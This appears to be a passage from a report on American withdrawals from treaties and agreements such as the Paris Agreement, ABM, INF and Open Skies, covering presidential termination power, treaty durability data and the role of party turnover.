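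Critics had also feared that other countries would stay in the agreement but do less. In AP's *US formally exits Paris pact aiming to curb climate change* (2020), a scientist named Mahowald worried that China, which had agreed to curb its emissions in a joint deal with Obama, might decide that it need not cut as much. This is hard to test because governments seldom explain why they chose a weaker target than they might have. Global emissions kept rising under the agreement, whether or not the United States was in it.

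Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimates that the second exit will add 0.1°C of warming to the 2.6°C that existing policies already point to by the end of the century. According to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), a UN report found in October 2026 that the world was heading for more warming than experts had projected a year earlier, and that the United States was a big reason. Both findings probably reflect the end of American climate policy more than the legal act of withdrawal.

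Specialists disagree about how American absence affects the negotiations. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Carbon Brief that talks might go better without Trump's officials, though reluctant governments could eventually use the American absence as an excuse. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator who helped design the Paris Agreement, thought agreement might become harder because the United States had often acted as a broker. The United States has also kept trying to influence climate policy from outside. In 2025 the administration threatened to impose tariffs on countries that backed a plan to cut shipping emissions, and to take away their negotiators' visa rights. Governments then postponed the plan.

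### The memorandum of January 7, 2026

Three weeks before the second Paris exit took effect, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 35 international bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The order followed a review he had requested in February 2025, which covered every international organization the United States supported and every treaty to which it was a party.

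Most of the 66 entries are organizations, and some are obscure, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. One is the International Law Commission, whose drafts became the Vienna Convention's rules on leaving treaties. Another is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The panel has no exit procedure because any UN member may take part, so a government leaves by no longer attending or paying. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". It also says that Trump's review is still going on, so more exits may follow.

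The 1992 climate convention is on the UN list. Rubio said the administration had found the institutions to be "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful", and in some cases a threat to American sovereignty. *STATEMENT* (2026), from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called leaving the convention a blunder that gave up American advantage "for nothing in return". Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said leaving would harm American jobs and living standards (UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026)).

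The United States gave the UN secretary-general written notice of its withdrawal from the convention on February 27, 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then it remains a party bound by all its duties, though it has stopped paying its share, usually about 22 percent of the core budget. Some news reports in January 2026 announced that it had already left, but only written notice starts the process. No other country has ever announced that it would leave the convention.

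Several climate specialists expected little practical change, because the United States had already stopped taking part. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that an American exit ten years earlier would have seriously threatened the convention, but that the shift to cleaner energy had since gone too far for the treaties to collapse.

### Could a later president rejoin?

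Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with one signature, and the return took effect 30 days later. Later presidents may find it harder, because only parties to the climate convention can be parties to the Paris Agreement. Once the US withdrawal from the convention takes effect, a president who wants to rejoin the agreement must first rejoin the convention, which the United States originally joined with the Senate's approval.

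Jean Galbraith, a treaty specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 approval is still valid, so a president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. If she is right and a president acted on January 20, 2029, the United States would be back in the convention 90 days later, on April 20, and could be back in the Paris Agreement by late May.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, thinks there is a very strong case that a president can rejoin a Senate-approved treaty without asking Congress again. She notes that Jimmy Carter took the United States back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress, and that George W. Bush and Biden each did the same with UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization. These precedents are helpful but not exact, because Congress had authorized both memberships by joint resolution and the Senate had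 never approved either as a treaty.

Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist at Columbia, cautions that no court has tested Galbraith's theory. Depledge believes that rejoining would require a new Senate vote and that the United States therefore has "no way back". If all 100 senators voted, 67 would have to agree, on a subject that has divided the parties since Kyoto. If a president rejoined on Galbraith's theory, opponents could sue, and other governments might hesitate to rely on American membership during the case. It is also unsettled whether a president may unilaterally withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty, though presidents have long done so.

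Eighteen House members traveled to the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 to press for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The House does not vote on Article II treaties.

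## Who can end an American agreement, and does its legal form make it last?

Presidents ended all five agreements on their own authority, although the Senate had approved three of them as treaties. The Constitution sets out how a president makes a treaty but not who may end one. Presidents took that power for themselves over about a century, and Congress began to resist only in 2019.

### How presidents came to end treaties alone

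The first American treaties to end under the Constitution ended by statute. In 1798, when war with France looked likely, Congress passed and President John Adams signed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1801 that treaties, like statutes, are the supreme law of the land, so only an act of the legislature can rescind them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), many later commentators regard the 1798 law as an anomaly, because Congress never again ended a treaty without relying on the president to notify the other government. Some think Congress was using its war powers.

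For most of the nineteenth century, Congress and the president shared the decision to end a treaty. Congress would authorize or instruct the president to give notice, or approve a notice he had already sent. When it called for an end to the treaty with Britain on the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that he and the president had a "duty to conform" to Congress's decision.

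Presidents gradually began to end agreements without Congress. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress. Executive branch lawyers were still cautious in 1909, when a memorandum described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. In 1927 Calvin Coolidge's administration ended a smuggling convention with Mexico, again without asking Congress. Franklin Roosevelt acted alone more often, and by the end of the twentieth century presidents usually did, and Congress seldom objected.

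Defenders of this practice point out that only the president speaks for the country abroad. They also compare treaties with appointments, since the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a cabinet secretary but not to fire one. Opponents compare treaties with statutes, which only another statute can repeal. Defenders reply that Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto but cannot make a treaty that the president refuses to ratify. That is true, but the power to refuse to ratify a treaty does not obviously include the power to end one already in force.

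Most specialists in American foreign relations law now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it. For two centuries Congress never forbade a withdrawal, so nobody needed to know what would happen if it did.

### What the courts declined to decide

The Supreme Court has considered the issue once, in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter wanted full relations with the communist government in Beijing, which required him to end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress had passed a law expressing its view that he should consult it first. He announced he would give notice of termination without its consent, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued.

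The trial court ruled that Carter needed Congress's approval to end the treaty. The appeals court reversed that decision and held that he could end this particular treaty alone. The Supreme Court then threw out the appeals court's ruling and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, but no majority of the justices agreed on why.

William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, called the dispute a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. He reasoned that the Constitution has no provision on ending treaties and that different treaties might need different procedures, so judges had no standard to apply. Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote for dismissal because he thought the case was premature, as Congress as a body had taken no formal action against Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only William Brennan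 addressed whether Carter had acted lawfully, and he would have upheld the decision because a president's power to recognize foreign governments covered the break with Taiwan.

The case left Carter's decision in place without establishing that a president may end a treaty alone. Lower courts have since cited Rehnquist's opinion, which only four justices supported, when dismissing similar suits.

One of these was *Kucinich v. Bush*, which Representative Dennis Kucinich and other House members brought over the ABM Treaty in June 2002. A federal judge in Washington dismissed it that December, six months after the treaty had ended. He held that the dispute was a political question and that the members lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury, but the members claimed an injury to Congress as a whole.

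### The Open Skies notice

To protect the Open Skies Treaty, the House Armed Services Committee proposed in 2019 to cut off Pentagon money for withdrawing from it unless the administration met certain conditions. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide on withdrawal. Congress settled for a weaker measure, a waiting period in the defense authorization act for 2020. At least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, the secretaries of state and defense had to tell four committees that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the treaty's other members.

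Trump signed the act on December 20, 2019, but announced that he would follow the provision only as far as it was consistent with his exclusive powers. In May 2020 the White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, whether he had to wait. They said he did not, but recommended that he respect the waiting period where practical as a courtesy to Congress. On May 22 the two secretaries wrote to congressional leaders to confirm both points the law required, and the administration notified the treaty's other members the same day. Members of both parties objected, as Reif and Bugos (2020) report in *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*.

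The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (September 2020) argues that the president alone may decide to give notice under a treaty's exit clause, and that Congress may not delay that notice. It reasons that the Constitution gives the president the power to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy, and that giving notice does both. The office relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" printed in their passports. The Court held that only the president may decide which governments the United States recognizes and that Congress could not make him contradict his own decision.

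The comparison with *Zivotofsky* is the weakest part of the argument. The Court found that Congress had no power resembling the president's power of recognition, but the Senate shares in making treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch had long maintained that a president could leave a treaty without Congress's approval, but it had apparently never before argued in public that Congress could not restrict him. The office's opinions guide the rest of the executive branch but do not bind courts or Congress.

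The 120-day waiting period would have delayed the American exit from the Open Skies Treaty until after Trump left office. If Trump had told Congress on May 22, 2020, and then waited, he could have given notice to the other members on September 19 at the earliest. The exit would then have taken effect on March 19, 2021, after Joe Biden became president on January 20. International law lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so Biden could have kept the United States in the treaty by sending a letter. He might not have done so, since he later declined to rejoin. But staying in would have been much easier than rejoining, which may require a new Senate vote.

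After the exit, some members of Congress proposed a declaration that Trump had broken the law, but Congress did not pass it.

### The NATO statute

In December 2023 Congress went further and, for the first time, prohibited a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. Section 1250A of the defense authorization act for 2024 bars the president from suspending, terminating, denouncing or withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO, unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes a law. It also bars funding for an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days ahead. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of its two main sponsors.

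If a president defied the law, a challenger would first have to get past *Goldwater*. The statute helps, because Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the political question doctrine. In an earlier round of the passport dispute, *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), eight justices held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, even when the subject is foreign policy. A president's lawyers would answer that Rehnquist's opinion concerned a treaty that promised to defend an ally by force, as the NATO treaty does.

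Standing is the harder obstacle. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to let individual legislators sue over an injury to the legislature as a whole, but it has suggested that a chamber that formally authorizes a suit has a better chance. An early Senate version of section 1250A would have created a procedure for authorizing such a suit, but House and Senate negotiators dropped that procedure. A private company might sue instead, because American law gives NATO countries easier terms for arms exports and government contracts, and leaving NATO could put that business in doubt.

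A court that heard the case would probably use the test from a 1952 dispute over Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that test, a president who acts against a statute wins only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone, and judges treat such claims with suspicion. The examples of presidents who ended treaties alone in the twentieth century would be of limited help to him, since those presidents were not defying a statute. The Congressional Research Service concludes that both sides would have serious arguments, and notes that the Justice Department had not withdrawn the 2020 opinion as of February 2026. Courts might have time to rule, because NATO's exit clause requires a year's notice, and in *Goldwater* three courts ruled within a year of Carter's announcement.

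Even if the statute is fully enforceable, it only prevents a formal exit. Article 5 of the NATO treaty lets each member decide what help to give an ally under attack, so a president could keep the United States in NATO while making clear that he would send very little. The statute also covers only the NATO treaty. Congress had passed no similar law for the climate convention, another treaty the Senate had approved, when Trump gave notice of leaving it.

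An agreement approved by both houses of Congress may be no harder for a president to leave than a treaty. Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that presidents would find these congressional-executive agreements harder to leave. But *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* (Klehm 2020) describes a Justice Department opinion from October 2018, which held that Trump could lawfully leave the North American Free Trade Agreement on his own, though Congress had approved it by statute. Trump renegotiated the agreement instead, so the opinion was never tested in court.

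### Do treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested whether the choice between the two kinds of agreement matters to a foreign partner if a president can withdraw from either without anyone else's approval. He took the 7,966 agreements that the United States had concluded between 1982 and 2012 from the State Department's list of agreements in force, and used a companion guide to find the year in which any of them dropped off. Article II treaties, which he identified by their Senate document numbers, made up only 5 percent of the total. A fifth of all the agreements had ended, after 7.3 years on average.

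Comparing average lifetimes would have been misleading, because most of the agreements were still in force and nobody knew how long they would last. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and Nyarko borrowed their solution, survival analysis. It estimates the hazard, which is the risk that an agreement that has lasted until now will end in the next year. In the version he used, the Cox model, the hazard at age *t* is

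*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at that age, *x* stands for the agreement's characteristics, such as whether it is a treaty, and *β* measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk. Nyarko's estimates of *β* for treaties include −1.17 and −1.32, depending on which agreements he counted. Since *e*^(−1.2) is about 0.3, a treaty's risk of ending in a given year was roughly 30 percent of a comparable executive agreement's.

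According to Nyarko, a typical executive agreement of 1982 had a 50 percent chance of ending by 2012, and a comparable treaty had a 15 percent chance. These figures look slightly too high. In the working-paper version, he reads them from a graph of the cumulative hazard, which adds up the yearly risks and is not itself a probability. The chance that an agreement has ended is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard. This gives 39 percent for the executive agreement and 14 percent for the treaty, close to the 40 and 14 percent that he takes from another graph in the same paper. On these numbers, an executive agreement was still nearly three times as likely to end.

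To make the agreements comparable, Nyarko controlled for the president who signed them, their subject and the partner country. He also controlled for whether one party held both the White House and Congress, and for how many loyal votes the president could expect in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version of the analysis, including when he used a second statistical model. They also lasted longer when he discarded up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, in case those were sole executive agreements that Congress had never approved. But his typical agreement is a defense agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years, and only 1 percent of defense agreements were treaties, so the treaty in that comparison is mostly a product of the statistical model.

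### Cause or marker?

One explanation is that choosing a treaty shows foreign governments that a president is serious. Lisa Martin, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that winning two thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that only a president who means to keep a promise will try. If she is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has few allies in the Senate and a treaty is hardest to pass. Nyarko did find a wider gap in those years, but the difference was small (*β* of −1.32 versus −1.17). He calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could have passed a treaty without votes from the other party.

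Nyarko also suggests that the difference could survive as a convention. If children always keep a "pinky promise" but sometimes break ordinary ones, they have a reason to continue treating the two differently, even though linking fingers takes no effort.

Making a treaty may signal that a president is serious about it, but not that his successors will be. Nixon's work to get the ABM Treaty through the Senate was no evidence of what George W. Bush would want in 2001. For a treaty to bind later presidents in practice, something else has to outlast the president who signed it, most likely broad support in both parties.

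The treaty form may only mark agreements that would have lasted anyway. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that presidents usually choose treaties to reassure foreigners. In several well-known cases senators insisted on the form, including the Moscow Treaty of 2002, although Russia had asked only that the deal be binding. Presidents may also choose the Article II route when they expect to win easily, and presidents or senators may save it for agreements with large and lasting stakes. The durability of treaties would then be a byproduct of how the form was chosen. Proposals that fail in the Senate, like the UN disability convention, never enter the data.

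The Iran deal shows why it matters whether treaty form causes durability or only marks agreements that would have lasted anyway. Obama could not have made the deal last by submitting it as a treaty, because the Senate he faced would have rejected it. The two-thirds rule may still make treaties somewhat more durable by forcing presidents to bargain with opponents, who then have less reason to attack the result later. This is plausible, but Nyarko's data cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that popular agreements become treaties and also last.

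### What the data leave out

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raises the most damaging objection, that many agreements end because the parties meant them to. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States made four agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan, each with its own list of products and amounts. Nyarko's method would count the end of each one as a failure, though the two countries were cooperating throughout.

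A fixed term can also make a promise easier to keep. Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term let them all sign because each could bargain again when it ended. They revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Koremenos examined a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States, and found that American executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date and to concern subjects where conditions change unpredictably.

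She adds that a permanent promise may require little. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of unlimited duration whose vague terms changed its conduct less than the coffee quotas did. An agreement may therefore last because nobody had much reason to leave it.

Swaine points out that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. An agreement drops off the list whether the United States withdrew, its partner abandoned it, or both replaced it with something better. START I counts as an ending even though it ran its full term, while an agreement that everyone ignores can stay on the list for decades. Nyarko defends counting expiry, arguing that governments may choose a short term because they doubt each other, but Swaine replies that nobody can tell how often that is the reason, or which government was in doubt.

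Nyarko controls for subject, comparing farm agreements with other farm agreements, which answers part of Koremenos's objection. But within a subject, the short-term deals may still be executive agreements and the permanent ones treaties. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"* (Cohen 2019) suggests that the important distinction may be between congressional-executive agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text and those that presidents make under an old general authorization. The first kind may last about as long as treaties, while the second may end sooner, perhaps because officials can replace them without a new vote. Most executive agreements are of the second kind.

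The study found that Article II treaties stay in force longer than other American agreements, but how much of the gap reflects reliability is unknown. Presidents are also using these treaties less. The Senate approved only 19 during Obama's eight years, and *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes the Article II process as "dying a slow death for decades" while nonbinding agreements multiply.

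### Three treaties among five exits

Nyarko's data contain none of the five withdrawals. The ABM Treaty dates from 1972, ten years before his data begin, and the other four withdrawals came after his data end. The INF and Open Skies treaties would have counted as still in force in 2012. Three of the five agreements the United States left were Article II treaties, even though treaties made up only a twentieth of his sample.

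| Agreement | Legal form | American participation |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 31 years |
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | Almost 30 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | Almost 19 years |
| Paris Agreement, second membership | Executive agreement | 4 years, 11 months |
| Paris Agreement, first membership | Executive agreement | 4 years |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | 2 years, 4 months |

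These withdrawals do not show that treaties are riskier than other agreements. The list includes only agreements the United States left, so it omits the many treaties it kept. Major arms control deals also tend to be treaties, so most arms control exits would be from treaties even if treaties were as reliable as other agreements.

The lengths of membership fit Nyarko's finding. American membership in the shortest-lived of the three treaties lasted almost four times as long as the longest membership under the other forms. Six cases prove little, and the lengths partly reflect when the agreements were made, since an agreement made in 2015 could not have lasted thirty years by now. But the United States left both the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement under the first new president after they were made, and it left none of the treaties that soon. When a president decided to leave a treaty, the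 Senate's earlier approval did not stop him or delay him beyond the treaty's notice period.

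## Does a change of party in the White House explain the exits?

A president can withdraw the United States from nearly any agreement without asking Congress, so how long the country stays in one depends heavily on who the next presidents are. In the table below, (R) marks a Republican and (D) a Democrat. The Paris Agreement appears twice because the United States joined it twice.

| Agreement | Made by | Legal form | American participation | Left by | What the next Democrat did |
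|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon (R) | Article II treaty | 1972–2002, almost 30 years | George W. Bush (R) | Obama did not restore it |
| INF Treaty | Reagan (R) | Article II treaty | 1988–2019, 31 years | Trump (R) | Biden did not restore it |
| Open Skies Treaty | George H. W. Bush (R) | Article II treaty | 2002–2020, almost 19 years | Trump (R) | Biden declined to rejoin |
| Iran deal | Obama (D) | Political commitment | 2016–2018, 2 years, 4 months | Trump (R) | Biden tried to restore it and failed |
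| Paris Agreement, first time | Obama (D) | Executive agreement | 2016–2020, 4 years | Trump (R) | Biden rejoined |
| Paris Agreement, second time | Biden (D) | Executive agreement | 2021–2026, 4 years, 11 months | Trump (R) | No Democrat has held office since |

Every withdrawal came under a Republican president who had succeeded a Democrat. But only the withdrawals from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement undid the other party's work. Republican presidents had signed the other three agreements: George W. Bush left Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Trump left Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and George H. W. Bush's Open Skies Treaty.

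Democrats did not treat the exits alike either. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office and spent more than a year trying to revive the Iran deal. Neither he nor Obama brought back any of the three treaties.

### Why Democrats did not restore the treaties

Part of the reason is practical, since the ABM and INF treaties no longer existed and bringing either back would have meant negotiating a new one with Russia and winning 67 votes in the Senate. Open Skies still existed when Biden took office. His administration reviewed whether and how it could return (Reif and Bugos 2021, *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*), then decided against it.

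Democrats had also come to value the freedom that two of the exits gave them. The Congressional Research Service found in its 2010 review that the Clinton administration had explored a long-range missile defense before Bush took office, and that Congress gave missile defense programs nearly all the money that presidents of both parties requested. When Obama negotiated New START with Russia, he kept missile defense on a separate track, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Missile Defense* (2010).

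Acton's *U.S. National Missile Defense Policy* (2015) describes this policy as "remarkably stable" since the end of the Cold War and attributes the stability to a balance among foreign threats, domestic politics, technology and money. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* claims that few people would openly propose returning to the treaty. Heritage had long wanted the exit, but Obama's conduct supports the claim.

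Biden likewise made use of the INF exit he inherited. During his presidency, the United States deployed Typhon to the Philippines and agreed to station such weapons in Germany.

### Counting the changes of party

The ABM Treaty survived three changes of party, when Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford in 1977, Reagan replaced Carter in 1981, and Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush in 1993. It ended after the fourth, when George W. Bush replaced Clinton. The INF Treaty also survived three changes of party and ended after the fourth. Open Skies survived one, Obama's arrival in 2009. The Iran deal and both memberships in the Paris Agreement survived none.

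The direction of a change in party mattered more than the number of changes. No Democrat who replaced a Republican withdrew from any of these agreements. The ABM Treaty survived one change from a Democrat to a Republican, when Reagan took office, and the INF Treaty survived one when George W. Bush did. None of the other agreements survived such a change.

These counts include only agreements that the United States left, so they make American agreements look more fragile than they are. To correct this error, called selection on the outcome, the counts must also include agreements that the United States could have left but did not.

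Three treaties make useful comparisons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from getting nuclear weapons, except the five that had tested them before 1967. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. New START was in force from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026.

| Agreement | Changes of party survived | Of these, from a Democrat to a Republican | How American participation ended |
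|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 3 | 1 | Withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 3 | 1 | Withdrawal |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1 | 0 | Withdrawal |
| Iran deal | 0 | 0 | Withdrawal |
| Paris Agreement, first time | 0 | 0 | Withdrawal |
| Paris Agreement, second time | 0 | 0 | Withdrawal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8 | 4 | Still a member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 | 3 | Still a member |
| New START | 3 | 2 | Expiry |

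The agreements that the United States left went through eight changes from a Democratic to a Republican president, and six of those changes led to a withdrawal. Including the three other treaties raises the number of changes to 17 but adds no withdrawals, so the share that led to a withdrawal falls from three quarters to about one third. The nine agreements together also went through 12 changes from a Republican to a Democratic president, and none led to a withdrawal.

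The one-third share is not a forecast either, because the three added treaties are famous and including the thousands of routine agreements in Nyarko's data would lower it much further. But many of the agreements that lower the share are poor comparisons for a promise that restrains American power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons while barring most other countries from having any, and the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons when the ban on them took effect. Neither treaty forbade something that a later president badly wanted, whereas the ABM Treaty blocked George W. Bush's missile defense and the INF Treaty blocked missiles for Asia.

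New START is a closer match, and it narrowly survived the first Trump presidency. Its original term ended on February 5, 2021, sixteen days after Biden took office. Trump had wanted to renegotiate the treaty and had done nothing to extend it, while Biden quickly renewed it for five years, according to City AM's *US informs Russia it will not rejoin Open Skies arms control pact*. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have expired in 2021 without either country having to withdraw.

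Five treaties between Washington and Moscow limiting missiles, warheads or missile defenses have entered into force, and none is in force today. The United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, START I and New START expired, and New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011. A rival that looked only at withdrawals would miss three of the five endings.

### What new leaders usually change

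Political scientists have studied whether foreign policy changes with the leader in many countries besides the United States. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, examined military alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. They asked whether policy changed more when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters than the previous leader did, as an American president from the other party does.

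*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) reports that foreign policy changed when a leader's supporters changed, but less in democracies. The data cover every country with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. In alliances, UN votes and sanctions, democracies were at least as consistent as other states and often more so. The exception was trade, where both kinds of government tended to change policy when the leader's supporters changed.

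Mattes gives two reasons why policy is stable in democracies. A candidate who needs about half the voters to win will share some of them with his predecessor, so he has less reason to change course. If he still wants to, legislatures, courts and civil servants can stop or slow him. A South African court, for instance, ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and South Africa is still a member.

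This second reason suggests that American treaty commitments should be less stable than those of other democracies. No American court has ever stopped a president from leaving a treaty, and Congress did not forbid a president to leave one on his own until 2023. Mattes' own examples are consistent with this. She observes that Trump stayed in NATO partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it, and that Congress kept him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Congress did much less to protect the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties.

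New leaders also affect agreements that their predecessors signed but did not ratify. *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (Böhmelt 2019) found that, for multilateral treaties since the Cold War, ratification became less likely after a leader with a different base of support replaced one who had plausibly favored the treaty. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which Clinton had signed. In 2019, Trump announced that the United States would not be bound by the Arms Trade Treaty, which Obama had signed and sent to the Senate. The table of exits omits both because the United States never ratified them, so it understates how much a change of party can undo.

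*Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu, Licht and Wolford, 2021) describes a different danger, the "turnover trap". When a new leader takes office, foreign rivals do not know how willing he is to fight. Even if he would rather avoid war, he has a reason to act tough, because an early reputation for toughness may deter challenges for years. His rivals have the same reason to act tough toward him, and the posturing can end in a clash even if both sides prefer peace.

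The trap arises only when a leader's intentions are unclear and he expects to stay in office long enough to benefit from a reputation. The model predicts that in democracies this will usually be a leader with no ties to his predecessor's supporters, such as a president from the other party. In autocracies it will be an heir who keeps his predecessor's coalition, because he can expect a long rule. Ratner explains in *The Leftovers* that an heir's plans are still hard to read because an autocrat has so much personal power. Among strategic rivals between 1918 and 2007, disputes were less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for these two kinds of leader.

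The model concerns military disputes, not treaties, so it cannot explain the exits. It does suggest that shows of toughness are more likely early in a presidency, and the dates partly match. Trump announced the first Paris exit after four months in office and gave notice of the second within a week of returning. Bush gave notice of leaving the ABM Treaty after almost eleven months, and Trump left the Iran deal after almost sixteen. But Trump waited 21 months to announce that he would leave the INF Treaty and 40 months to give notice on Open Skies, the two cases in which he accused Russia of breaking the treaty. In the other four exits, the president acted on a position that he or his party had held before he took office.

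### Polarization

In his first address to Congress as president, in April 2021, Biden said that foreign leaders kept telling him they saw that America was back, and asking for how long. The political scientist Rachel Myrick took the title of her article *America Is Back—but for How Long?* (2021) from that remark. She argues that growing hostility between the parties is making American promises less stable.

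Myrick distinguishes two kinds of polarization in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (2026). Ideological polarization means the parties' policies move further apart, and affective polarization means people come to dislike the other party and its voters. Both have grown in the United States over the past three decades. Policy differences lead a new president to want different agreements, and dislike of the other party gives him a reason to undo his predecessor's work whatever its merits. Myrick thinks the one unifying theme of Trump's first-term foreign policy was dismantling what Obama had done.

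Polarization can also weaken an agreement before anyone leaves it. Janusch argued that it pushes presidents toward legal forms their successors can easily drop. According to Myrick, some of Obama's advisers first expected moderate Republicans to support a nuclear deal with Iran, but the issue became part of the contest for the 2016 Republican nomination. When the 47 senators sent their open letter, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that they were undermining thousands of other American executive agreements.

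The exits may in turn widen the gap between the parties. In January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, researchers told some Americans that experts expected the United States to leave the Paris Agreement and told others that experts expected it to stay. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that signs of withdrawal weakened support for the agreement, especially among the withdrawing leader's own supporters. If this holds outside a survey, a president who leaves an agreement makes it less popular in his own party, and the party's next candidate has less reason to promise a return.

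Myrick's explanation fits the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement well, since Obama made both without a single Republican vote. It fits the three treaties less well, because leaving a treaty made by Nixon or Reagan does not undo a Democrat's achievement, and the ABM exit did not cause a major fight between the parties.

Myrick also points out that American parties disagree less about foreign policy than parties in many other democracies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Israel. Sanctions, defense spending and economic competition with other great powers still draw support from both parties. Polarization is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a climate agreement than an agreement on a subject where the parties want the same thing. Even then, a commitment is not necessarily safe, because both parties may prefer not to be bound.

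### Change within the Republican Party

A change in what Republicans wanted from arms control more easily explains the withdrawals from the three treaties. In 1972 a Republican president sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, and only two senators voted against it. In 2010 the Senate voted on New START, a traditional arms control treaty with equal limits for both countries. Obama raised his planned spending on the nuclear arsenal to $85 billion to win votes, but only 13 Republicans voted for the treaty and 26 voted against it.

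Many Republicans, including members of Congress, had also campaigned against some treaties before Bush and Trump left them. Conservatives had wanted to end the ABM Treaty since the 1980s so that the country could build missile defenses. In October 2019, seven months before Trump gave notice on Open Skies, Senators Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal.

The same change has reached climate policy. A Republican president brought the 1992 climate convention to the Senate, and it has been in force since 1994. It survived four changes of party, including two from a Democrat to a Republican, before Trump gave notice in February 2026. Ten years ago it would have belonged among the agreements that had survived in the table above. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) warns that letting presidents leave and rejoin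 major agreements at will creates "profound instability" in American foreign relations.

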